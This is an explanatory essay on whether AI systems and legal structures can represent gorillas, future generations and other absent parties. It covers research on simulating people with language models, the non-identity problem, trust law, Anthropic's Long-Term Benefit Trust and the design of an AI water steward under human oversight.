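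Tehanu and the software company Adastra had a model read hundreds of scientific papers, along with field data, and rank the gorillas' needs, such as safety, food and health. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists itself and Anthropic among the suppliers. Adastra says the ranking identified the animals' "true priorities more accurately than scientists", but gives no data. It is hard to see how this could have been tested, since the model learned from scientists' papers and the gorillas could not confirm the ranking. Tehanu's description for a 2025 IUCN congress session was more modest, referring to "simple AI-inferred interests" and a proof of concept.

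People earn money by doing tasks that the system links to those needs. A ranger who removes a snare can trigger a payment, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). ExplorersWeb also lists planting trees and setting up cameras as possible tasks. The money came from existing conservation funds. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, tracks who was paid for what. It can show that a payment followed a report of a snare, but it can't rule out that the person who removed the snare also set it. Ledgard foresaw this kind of fraud and worse, such as a community holding a rare animal hostage for higher payments.

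Tehanu is also the gorillas' trustee, so the company interprets their interests, controls the wallet, runs the scheme and reports on its success. The supporters writing for Brookings concede that human trustees will need to be chosen through a robust process, with safeguards to make them act as fiduciaries.

The gorillas contribute their noses, their presence and the behaviour scientists have recorded. They gave the system no instructions and could not have noticed a payment, although the World Economic Forum says they have shifted from passive beneficiaries to "active participants". Birch (2025), in *Animal Hackers*, more precisely places the gorilla "in the middle, between the budget holder and the care giver". A budget set aside for a named gorilla would work in much the same way.

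### Is it still worth doing?

Supporters can accept all this and still defend the scheme. Brookings argues that people already put prices on nature while ignoring the interests of the creatures in it, and that a living gorilla should be worth more to its neighbours than a dead one. Direct payments could reach poor households quickly. McSharry expects them to create jobs for young Rwandans, and thinks automatic records will save the expense of sending people to verify every task. Ledgard adds that AI developers will neglect species that have neither money nor data, so a wallet that pays people to collect data would help bring those species to developers' attention.

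Guesgen (2021), in *Can we save the planet by paying animals, plants and bacteria*, asked who would decide what is on an animal's wish list and how anyone would measure success. Shaun Awatere, a Māori researcher interviewed for the article, said of natural accounting generally that describing conservation in monetary terms can put some people off. Reports of Tehanu's estimate of the gorillas' value also differ, with Brookings giving nearly $1.4 billion and Finextra $1.55 billion. ExplorersWeb objects that a computer cannot be held accountable for how it spends the money.

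The question about success is the most damaging, because the pilot has produced no public evidence that the gorillas are better off. In August 2023, a year before the first payment, trackers and vets in the same park rescued an infant called Ingabire from a wire snare (Gorilla Doctors' *Intervention Report*). The number of mountain gorillas was also already increasing. To learn whether wallets help, Tehanu would have to pay for patrols through them in some areas and through ordinary wages in others, then compare how many snares independent teams find in each.

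An agent could also give the gorillas a small say. They cannot state what they want, but the agent could record how far they move when cattle, researchers or tourists come near and whether they return. If they kept moving away from tourists, it would be reasonable to infer that they want fewer visits. Acting on that would cost the park money, because foreign visitors have paid $1,500 each for an hour with the gorillas. The people who put money in the gorillas' wallet might also prefer a different conclusion.

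## Can a language model speak for people not yet born?

An agent could learn something from seeing a gorilla move away from tourists, but people not yet born cannot react to anything. Suppose a dry town is deciding whether to let farms and factories pump heavily from its aquifer, the underground water it depends on. Pumping would create jobs for forty years but leave little water by 2100. A councillor proposes that a language model attend the meeting and speak as a resident of the town in 2100.

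Researchers have suggested similar uses of AI in real negotiations. In *AI Agents in Global Governance*, Albrecht (2025) quotes colleagues at the United Nations University who call climate decisions a strong example of where AI could represent future generations.

### How a model stands in for someone

The simplest way to have a model answer as another person would is to put a short profile in the prompt, such as "a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican". Developers can also fine-tune the model on many people's survey answers, so that it learns which people tend to give which answers, or add much more information about one individual to the prompt, such as the transcript of a long interview. Researchers call a model that copies a particular real person a digital twin.

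The wording of the request also affects accuracy. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a decades-old survey of people's beliefs in many countries. For three of the models, asking how a person from a given country would answer gave more realistic results than telling the model to be that person. With GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction moved answers toward the real survey results by more than twice as much as assigning the persona did. A first-person speech by "a resident of 2100" is therefore probably less accurate than a forecast about those residents, though it may be more moving.

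### How well simulations match living people

In the best-known test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their life story and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers after the researchers removed the questions they were testing, and close equivalents, from the information it received.

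People gave the same answer both times on 79.5% of questions, so no simulation could be expected to do much better than that. Giving everyone the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The last column below shows how far each method got from the lower figure to the higher one:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3}$$

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of possible gain |
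|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |

The interviews clearly helped, but a demographic profile was almost useless for telling individuals apart. The extra information did not improve predictions of how people played games for real money.

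Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got worse results from a harder test. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the people's at only about 0.20 on average. On a measure of accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, but several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

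The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes that people discuss in an interview about their lives, while Peng and colleagues chose subjects further from the information the twins had been given. Nobody can interview a resident of 2100, whose views would be even further from the information a model has.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found the same lack of variety when they used demographic profiles, with simulated answers varying 70% as much as people's. Using interviews and survey answers raised that to 87% and narrowed the accuracy gaps between income groups and between education groups.

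Minorities can suffer most when language models misrepresent people. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that models can misportray and flatten a group. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues explain in *AI Automatons* (2025) that a model misportrays a group when it gives outsiders' ideas of what the group thinks, and flattens it when it treats the members as all the same.

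Averages for whole groups are easier to predict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews and correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. But researchers could check its predictions because living Europeans had answered the surveys.

The thin profiles are the most relevant to the council, because a model would know even less about a resident of 2100 than a name and an occupation. In one of Park's tests, simulations built from demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 75% of the time. Their answers came mostly from the model's own defaults, as they did when models acted as trustees for imaginary voters. The councillors might therefore attribute to future residents answers about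 water that came mostly from the defaults of a model trained in the 2020s.

### Values change, and models underestimate it

Future people may also want different things than people today do. In 1920 few people would have guessed how their great-grandchildren would think about divorce, smoking or keeping animals in zoos.

Current models have trouble reproducing even changes in values that have already happened. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models with World Values Survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. The models generally placed a country close to its most recent results. But in the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement. Six countries had clearly reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of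 24 cases. *ChronoCulture* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models, which captured the direction of large shifts better than their size.

These models' training data could have covered all of those years. The models would have to predict the change by 2100 without any record of it, and a model that understates past change will probably understate future change too.

### Which people will exist?

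The philosopher Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the town pumps its aquifer, different people will move there for work, meet different partners and have children at different times. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, so it is a different child. After three generations, hardly anyone in the town would have existed if the council had saved the water. Parfit asked how many people alive today would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

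Imagine a woman, Lena, who lives in the town in 2100 after the wells have run dry. Her life is hard but well worth living. She cannot easily complain that the council made her worse off, because if it had saved the water, she would never have been born. Yet most people feel the council did something wrong.

Parfit argued that an outcome can be worse even if it has no victim. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. Some philosophers reply that the council still wronged Lena because she had a right to clean water, even though she is glad to be alive. Others accept that nobody was wronged. Parfit's principle seems the most useful for an advocate, but it doesn't cover cases where the number of people differs, and he never found a theory for those cases that satisfied him.

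A model playing Lena could argue without contradiction that the council should pump, since she exists because of the pumping. A model playing a resident of the town that saved its water could likewise thank the council for saving the water. Each character would defend the decision that led to her existence. The advocate should therefore speak for whoever will live in the town in 2100, as a mayor acts for residents who have not moved in yet. It should compare how well people would live under each plan.

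### Interests that almost anyone would have

Much of that comparison can be made without knowing anyone's preferences. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as basic liberties and income. The same could be said of drinkable water, healthy soil and protection from disease. To defend the town's interest in water, an AI advocate needs a hydrologist's estimate of how much water will be left in the aquifer, but it does not need to pretend to be Lena.

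Basic interests can still conflict. Supporters of pumping might say that forty years of wages would pay for schools and a pipeline, and that a richer town with less water would be better off. The preferences of people in 2100 would matter here, but nobody knows them. One reasonable response is to prefer plans that later residents can change, since they can start pumping from a full aquifer but may not be able to refill an empty one. This resembles Feinberg's argument for leaving a child an open future and has the same weakness, because saving the water also closes off whatever the lost income would have made possible.

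### Can hindsight provide a test?

Nobody can check now whether a model correctly predicts what people will value in 2100. But researchers could train a model only on text from before some past date, ask it what people would value later, and compare its answers with the historical record.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, the best-known framework for such tests. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022 and further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on each century's text. The 18 resulting models stand in for the people of their time, and a questionnaire scores their values on 19 dimensions. In the prediction test, an algorithm receives the preferences of one century after another and must produce a model whose values are close to those of later centuries.

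Some of the algorithms simply kept up with each century, while others tried to extend the trend. The most basic trend is a straight line:

$$\hat{v}_{n+1} = v_n + (v_n - v_{n-1})$$

If approval of some practice rose from 40% to 60% over a century, a straight line predicts 80% a century later and an impossible 120% two centuries after that. *ProgressGym* tested more elaborate methods, with mixed results. With one training technique, the best method that extended the trend scored 29.5, and the best that only kept up with it scored 23.3 (higher is better). With another technique, the best method that only kept up scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

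The larger problem is that Llama 3 was trained on the modern internet before it was trained on the old texts, so even the "thirteenth-century" model had information about later centuries. It was also compared with other models rather than with people, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used real survey answers instead. Its models predicted what groups of Chinese and American people would answer in 2017 and 2018, given each group's previous answers and news events from the years between. The best version for the American groups scored about 80%, compared with 54% for the same model without that information. But all the models came out years after 2018, so their training data may have included reports of the results. The main comparison also leaves out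 the obvious baseline of repeating each group's previous answer, which would be hard to beat on questions where opinion changes slowly.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date does not work reliably. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The largest include Talkie, which David Duvenaud, Nick Levine and Alec Radford trained on English text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, such as Ranke-4B, which has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has one for every year from 1999 to 2024.

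Even models trained only on old text can contain later information. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie's answers included the fact that Franklin Roosevelt had been president from 1933. Its other answers about the future reflected the period of its training data. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they treated a second world war as unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well such models predict text. Talkie needed about 41% more bits to encode text from after its cutoff than text from before it, and a modern Llama model did about as badly with text from after its own cutoff.

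Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 people. Compared with participants who talked with GPT-5.5, those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. This shows that a model representing another time can change living people's opinions, which is a reason for care if the model might be wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model with a strict cutoff can predict later values. Researchers could run one with ChronoGPT by asking the version with a 1999 cutoff how Brazilians would answer the World Values Survey in 2018. They could then compare its predictions with two simple baselines, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the latest trend continues. The model might fail because it is far less capable than current ones. Even a success would cover only about twenty years of change, while the council is asking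 about 2100.

### People who play future generations

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have asked people to speak for those not yet born. In their approach, Future Design, some participants act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the others.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the effect of representing future generations in a 2017 laboratory game. Groups of three chose between two sums of money. Choosing the larger sum lowered both of the next group's options by the difference between the two. In some groups, one member had to represent the groups still to come. Groups with a representative chose the smaller, sustainable sum 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without one.

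The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, used the method in 2015 to plan for 2060. Some groups of residents spoke for themselves, and others imagined living in 2060. The groups set different priorities and then negotiated a joint plan. Keishiro Hara, Saijo and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the groups that had imagined living in 2060.

The laboratory result is the stronger evidence, because the next groups were real and researchers could count the money they lost or kept. But the participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, and in a group of three, a representative needs to win over only one other person to have a majority. In Yahaba, nobody from 2060 could confirm that they wanted the plan. Future Design shows that giving people the role of speaking for future people can change what living people decide, which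 is useful even if those in the role guess poorly about the future.

A language model could represent future people more cheaply than a human participant, but some of the benefit may be lost. Saijo and colleagues have also tried having everyone imagine themselves as the next generation before deciding as themselves. If people become more generous because they have had to take that point of view, having a model do it for them would remove what makes the exercise work. An experiment could test this by giving three sets of groups the same arguments, delivered to one set by a participant, to another by an actor reading a script, and to the third by a model.

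### Avatars of a refugee, a soldier and a koala

Some researchers have already built AI avatars to speak for living groups who are missing from meetings. Albrecht's team at the United Nations University made two: Amina, a fictional woman who fled Sudan for a refugee camp in Chad, and Abdalla, a fictional fighter in Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. The system combined a language model with documents about the region, which another AI agent helped choose. Albrecht suggests that such avatars could help train negotiators, or assess needs where surveys would be dangerous.

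404 Media reported in July 2025 that people who tried the avatars in workshops had objected, some because refugees can speak for themselves. A paper on the project had suggested using avatars to make a quick case to donors. Albrecht told the outlet that the team was experimenting with the idea, not proposing it as a solution for the UN. In his own article, he warns that officials could use an avatar to justify policies against the interests of the people it represents, and says these people must be able to opt out.

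Olteanu and colleagues note that better models would not answer every such objection, since replacing people who have long been excluded from decisions repeats the exclusion. This objection is weaker for people who cannot attend because they do not yet exist. But a simulated resident of 2100 could take the place of the town's teenagers, who will live with the decision longer than the adults in the room.

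*Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking AI agent, based on interviews with specialists, that represented a koala in a discussion of bushfires. Fifteen design researchers tried it at a conference in late 2025. Participants found its American accent distracting and asked how anyone could check its claims. Several thought it was more of a teacher than an advocate, because it explained things but did not challenge them. They also asked how one koala could represent a whole population, let alone other species. Because the agent was always listening, people hesitated to speak and talked less to one another.

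Before meeting the koala, the same groups discussed how to represent a gum tree and a platypus without an AI voice. Their ideas included fire simulations, Indigenous knowledge and cameras worn by animals. Tran and colleagues conclude that such representation is possible without a voice, and that once a voice is added, every design choice affects how much authority people give it. The participants were not emergency planners, who might have reacted differently.

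### What the council could learn from it

Living people can correct a model that speaks for them. On Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on their users' behalf, users can edit or withdraw anything an agent has written. This matters because, as *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found, opinions the agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. People not yet born cannot edit what a model writes for them, so they could not correct the same similarity in their own supposed opinions.

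Whoever writes the instructions for a simulated resident of 2100 also decides how forceful it is. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran thousands of debates between agents over how to divide a budget. Agents had more influence on the result when their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. If the farmers' association and the local conservation group each brought a simulated resident to the meeting, the less cooperative one might prevail.

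The council would do better to use the model before the meeting. The model could read the geological reports, list the costs that fall after the pumping ends, and write the strongest argument that residents might make under each plan. Running several models with different instructions would show which arguments depend on the prompt. Councillors can check a claim that the wells will fail by 2085, and they can weigh an argument they had not considered, whether a person or a model wrote it. But they should not count a simulated resident's approval as consent, or treat the answers of a thousand simulated residents as an opinion poll. Even if all thousand accepted losing the water in return for the jobs, the council would still have no evidence that anyone living there in 2100 would agree.

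## Can trust law bind an AI to the interests of future people?

If the council votes to save the water, the next council can reverse the vote, and the residents of 2100 will not be there to object. Ines, an elderly farmer who owns the right to pump a tenth of the aquifer, wants more lasting protection. She would like her share to stay underground after she dies, with an AI agent to watch over it. The usual legal tool for this is a trust.

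### How a trust works

Imagine first that Ines only wants to provide for her three-year-old grandson. She hands her pumping rights and $1 million to her brother to look after for the boy on written terms. Ines is the settlor, her brother is the trustee, the boy is the beneficiary, and the rights and money are the trust property.

The brother becomes the legal owner, so the bank takes orders from him. But a trustee owes fiduciary duties to the beneficiaries and must follow the settlor's document, as Derks and Kohout (2025) explain in *Selecting the Right Trustee*. If he spends the money on a boat, an adult acting for the boy can sue to make him repay it. If he goes bankrupt, his own creditors cannot take the trust money.

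Courts already protect some people who do not exist yet. If a trust covers grandchildren not yet born, a judge can appoint someone to argue for them. Since 1958, English judges have been able to agree to changes in a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, provided the changes benefit them. But these beneficiaries are usually heirs to one family's money, and the advocate's job normally ends with the case, whereas Ines wants to help a whole town for more than seventy years.

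### Someone must be able to enforce it

Relatives of an Englishwoman named Ann Cracherode challenged her will, which left most of her property to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, Sir William Grant held that the gift failed and the property went to the relatives, and Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805. Grant wrote that there must be "somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". Benevolence covered more than charity, so no public official could supervise the bishop, and no individual could claim the money under the will.

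Lord Astor put nearly all the shares of the company that published *The Observer*, a British newspaper, into a trust whose purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trust void because nobody could enforce it and its purposes were too vague.

Judges tolerated a few exceptions. Business Law Today (2019) lists trusts for burial plots, animals and the saying of masses. Lawyers called them honorary trusts because a trustee could honour the settlor's wishes but nobody could compel him to.

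Charities avoid the problem because a public official, usually the attorney general, can take their trustees to court. A trust to protect a town's water would probably qualify as a charity. But attorneys general have few staff for this work, and charity law restricts political activity. An English charity cannot have changing the law as its purpose, and an American one that lobbies heavily can lose its tax exemption. An AI advocate meant to argue before a legislature may therefore need a different legal structure.

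Legislatures have authorized the purpose trust, which has a stated purpose instead of a beneficiary. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law published in 2000, allowed a wider range of these trusts, and by 2019 about 35 American states had adopted the code in some form. According to a trusts handbook quoted by JD Supra, an arrangement without beneficiaries may not be a true trust, because nobody has standing to enforce it. The person creating the trust can formally address this objection by naming an enforcer who may sue the trustees, but the enforcer loses nothing personally if the trustees do a bad job.

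Many settlors also appoint a protector. Foley's *Use of Trust Protectors in Trust Instruments* (2026) describes this person as an adviser who oversees the trust and steps in to ensure that the trustees honour the settlor's intent. Some trust documents let the protector remove a trustee or veto a decision. Duke University's *Business Succession Planning Using a Purpose Trust* (2023) describes a version for businesses in which the trustee holds the company's shares, a committee directs the trustee on major decisions, and the protector oversees both.

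### Rule by the dead

For centuries English law also limited how long a settlor could control property. Under the rule against perpetuities, each gift had to be certain from the start to either take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. If that person was a newborn who lived to 90, the limit was 111 years. The rule stopped landowners from tying up their estates for ever, though charities could still last indefinitely.

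England replaced the old formula with a flat 125 years in 2009. Many American states have gone further. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and Delaware did so for most property other than land in 1995. The motive was largely commercial. Rich families wanted trusts that could pass wealth down for generations without estate tax, and states wanted the fees. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule. The model code still limits many purpose trusts to 21 years, but Delaware lets them run for ever.

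Thomas Jefferson stated the objection to binding future generations in a letter to James Madison in 1789: "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". He meant that each generation may use the earth but has no right to govern the next. The objection is awkward for an advocate of future people, since a perpetual instruction would bind the people the advocate represents. By 2090 the town might have cheap desalinated water and want to sell its groundwater to pay for a hospital. Ines's trustees would then be stopping the residents from selling their own water. But draining the aquifer before then would also constrain those residents, and a court could not undo that as it could amend the trust.

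Under a doctrine called *cy-près* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a judge may redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become impossible or illegal. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. Slavery had ended by the time a Massachusetts court decided the case in 1867, so the court let the money go to helping freed people instead.

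Judges have been much less willing to change a purpose that is merely wasteful. Beryl Buck left oil shares to help the people of Marin County, one of the richest places in California. When the shares' value rose from around $10 million to more than $250 million, the foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. A court refused in 1986. Such strictness would protect the town's water from trustees with new plans for it, but it would also keep the hospital waiting. Purpose trusts outside charity law rely mainly on whatever amendment clause the settlor wrote, so Ines should say who may change the purpose, and on what evidence.

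### Two hundred years of compound interest

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen who had served apprenticeships. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest to grow for another hundred years, to £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

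In 1990 Franklin's Boston fund had almost $5 million and his Philadelphia fund a little over $2 million. His lending instructions had become hard to follow because factories had replaced apprenticeships and few borrowers qualified. Some who did never repaid. Boston's managers moved much of their money to a life insurance company, while Philadelphia kept more of its fund in loans and earned less. Both funds lasted the full two centuries, and Boston spent much of its first payment on a technical school that still exists.

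Fees can do more damage than a bad investment, because trustees take them every year. Suppose a fund of 1,000 grows at 3% a year after inflation for 200 years, first without fees and then with trustees taking one percentage point:

$$1{,}000 \times 1.03^{200} \approx 369{,}000$$

$$1{,}000 \times 1.02^{200} \approx 52{,}500$$

The fee leaves the beneficiaries about a seventh of what they would have had. Even over the 74 years to 2100, it would cost Ines's fund about half its final value. The English merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left a fortune to accumulate until every male descendant alive at his death had died. Parliament was so alarmed at how large the fortune might grow that it restricted such schemes in 1800. When his heirs finally divided the estate in 1859, legal costs and poor management had left it not much larger than the original sum.

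### The Bishop Estate

Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess, died in 1884 and left roughly 9% of Hawaii's land to found schools for children. Her will asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to choose the estate's five trustees. By the 1990s the estate was worth billions of dollars, and each trustee was earning $800,000 or more a year. The posts went to people with political connections, including a former speaker of the state House and a former president of the Senate.

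One trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, interfered so much in running the Kamehameha Schools that students, parents and teachers marched in protest in 1997. That August five respected Hawaii residents, including a federal judge, published the essay "Broken Trust" in a Honolulu newspaper. The attorney general, Margery Bronster, investigated, and the federal tax authority threatened to end the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. The state Senate refused to give Bronster another term in spring 1999, and all five trustees were gone by the end of that year.

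Judges chose this trust's trustees, a court reviewed its accounts, and the attorney general could sue. But the supervisors and the trustees belonged to the same small political world, and the beneficiaries were children. The arrangement ended because of pressure from people who saw the children every day and from a tax authority independent of Hawaii's politics, whereas the residents of 2100 have no parents or teachers who could protest on their behalf.

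### Patagonia

In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave the company away. He explained in a letter published by Patagonia that he could not be sure a buyer would keep its values, and that going public would have been a "disaster". All the voting shares, about 2% of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, worth about $3 billion, went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that spends the company's spare profits on protecting nature and, unlike most charities, may lobby freely.

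The trustees approve appointments to the company's board and changes to its charter. Fast Company Middle East adds that the trustees can remove the chief executive if the board fails to but can never sell the shares, and that an independent protector can enforce the purpose. The company argues that nobody has a reason to let the purpose drift, since nobody stands to profit personally.

But people can want control without wanting money. The family and their closest advisers oversee the trust, according to Fortune (2022), and a second Fortune article objected that the Chouinards had given away the profits while keeping the power. *Patagonia "Exits to Climate"*, which praised the gift and noted that it cost the family over $17 million in tax, had to ask readers for a copy of the trust documents. Most state laws also give little guidance on how to govern a purpose trust that controls a business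 (The Race to the Bottom's *Patagonia Founder Preserving Company Values, Protecting Nature, and Setting Precedent* (2022)).

So far the money has gone where it was meant to go. The New York Times reported in early 2024 that Holdfast had already given away more than $70 million. The trust will face a harder test when its trustees are people who never knew Chouinard and the company has a decade of poor results.

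### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust comes closer to representing future people. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors, and the company must warn them before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

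The company's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, including Paul Christiano, who had defined intent alignment. Trustees now choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists one empty seat and three newer trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

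No trustee may have a financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious route to capture. But the company is still involved in other ways. Trustees must notify a board committee of the people they plan to appoint, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

Critics have mostly asked whether the trustees could prevail in a dispute. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the lawyers who designed the trust (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The majority required rises over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that the trustees might therefore have no real power. Anthropic defends the trust as an experiment and argues that a design nobody could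 correct would also be dangerous.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven founders now hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The founders' share ends if fewer than three of them remain, for 90 days, in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

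A vacant board seat can matter as much as the terms of a trust. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The same post complained that the trust agreement was not public, as did Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, two weeks later. This kind of trust does not have to keep its agreement secret. The Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, publishes the agreement for its own Delaware purpose trust. Under an earlier version (Oversight Board, 2023), the individual trustees could amend the agreement only with the consent of Meta and a separate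 corporate trustee.

Enforcement is the weakest part. As Morley and colleagues described the Anthropic trust, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trust's stated purpose refers to humanity, but the people who can go to court are those whose profits the trustees may have to reduce. A stockholder might well still sue to defend the mission.

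### Building an AI steward

Ines cannot make an AI her trustee. A trustee has to own property and answer to a court, so it must be a human or an organisation with legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny AI personhood. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could get round such limits by forming a limited liability company, binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then having every human member withdraw. Other scholars doubt that the statutes governing these companies allow this. If it did work, a judge would have no human to hold responsible for what Ines's trustee did.

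A licensed trust company should therefore hold the pumping rights and the money. A three-person committee, with at least two members who drink the town's water, would direct the company. The AI steward would work for the committee by reading the well measurements and planning applications, drafting objections and recommending what to do. When the committee rejects a recommendation, it would write down why.

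The wording of the purpose matters even more with software than it did with the Bishop of Durham. A model told to "benefit future people" would have the freedom that the court denied him, and would use it according to its own defaults. Ines should write a purpose that a stranger could check, such as keeping the water table above a stated depth until 2100, and add her reasons. She should also let the committee and the protector, acting together, change the purpose if the town no longer needs the aquifer for drinking.

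Her protector would watch total spending on the trust company, committee and computing, which the document would cap. The protector would also watch every change to the steward's instructions, any payment or favour from someone who wants the water, and the water level, measured by a hydrologist whom neither the committee nor the AI company chose. If the level falls for two years while the steward reports that all is well, the protector can replace the supplier, dismiss committee members or go to court. The supplier needs particular attention because many data centres use water for cooling, and the steward's maker might one day want to build one nearby.

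By 2100 the steward will have run on dozens of different models. When one human trustee succeeds another, the deed and the duties stay the same. A new model can interpret the same deed differently, so the trust's decisions could drift even if no one changes the deed's wording. Before each switch, the trust company should run the new model on old cases and show the committee where its answers differ from the current model's, and the protector should have to approve the change.

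If the AI's maker goes bankrupt, the water is safe because the maker never owned it. Ines's trust could also outlive the trust company, since courts have long held that a trust does not fail for lack of a trustee, and a judge can appoint another. But a judge cannot order a replacement for a discontinued model, so the trust company should keep a copy of an openly available model that it can run itself, even a worse one. The committee should also be able to do the job by hand for a year.

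Trust law protects only what Ines put into the trust. Some western American states cancel water rights that owners leave unused for years, although Washington State has a programme that lets owners leave them unused without losing them. Her neighbours hold the other nine-tenths of the aquifer. If they pump it dry, her steward can object at council meetings, but trust law gives it no power over their wells. Restraining the neighbours would take legislation, and perhaps a public commissioner for future generations to press for it.

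## What do guardianship scandals show about the capture of advocates?

Ines could write her trustees' instructions, cap their fees and choose the protector who would watch them, but adults under guardianship rarely get such choices. A court puts someone else in charge of their money, home and often medical care, and they cannot simply dismiss that person. Decades of investigations show how these arrangements go wrong.

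### How a guardianship works

Each American state has its own guardianship law, but the procedures are similar. Clark's *Better Protection for Our Most Vulnerable Adults* described California's procedure for the state legislature in 2005. A relative, an official or a professional who wants to be the conservator petitions a judge. The person concerned and close relatives get at least 15 days' notice. A court investigator interviews her and reports whether she objects, and the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that she cannot manage. In an emergency, a judge could appoint a temporary conservator with five days' notice, or with none for good cause.

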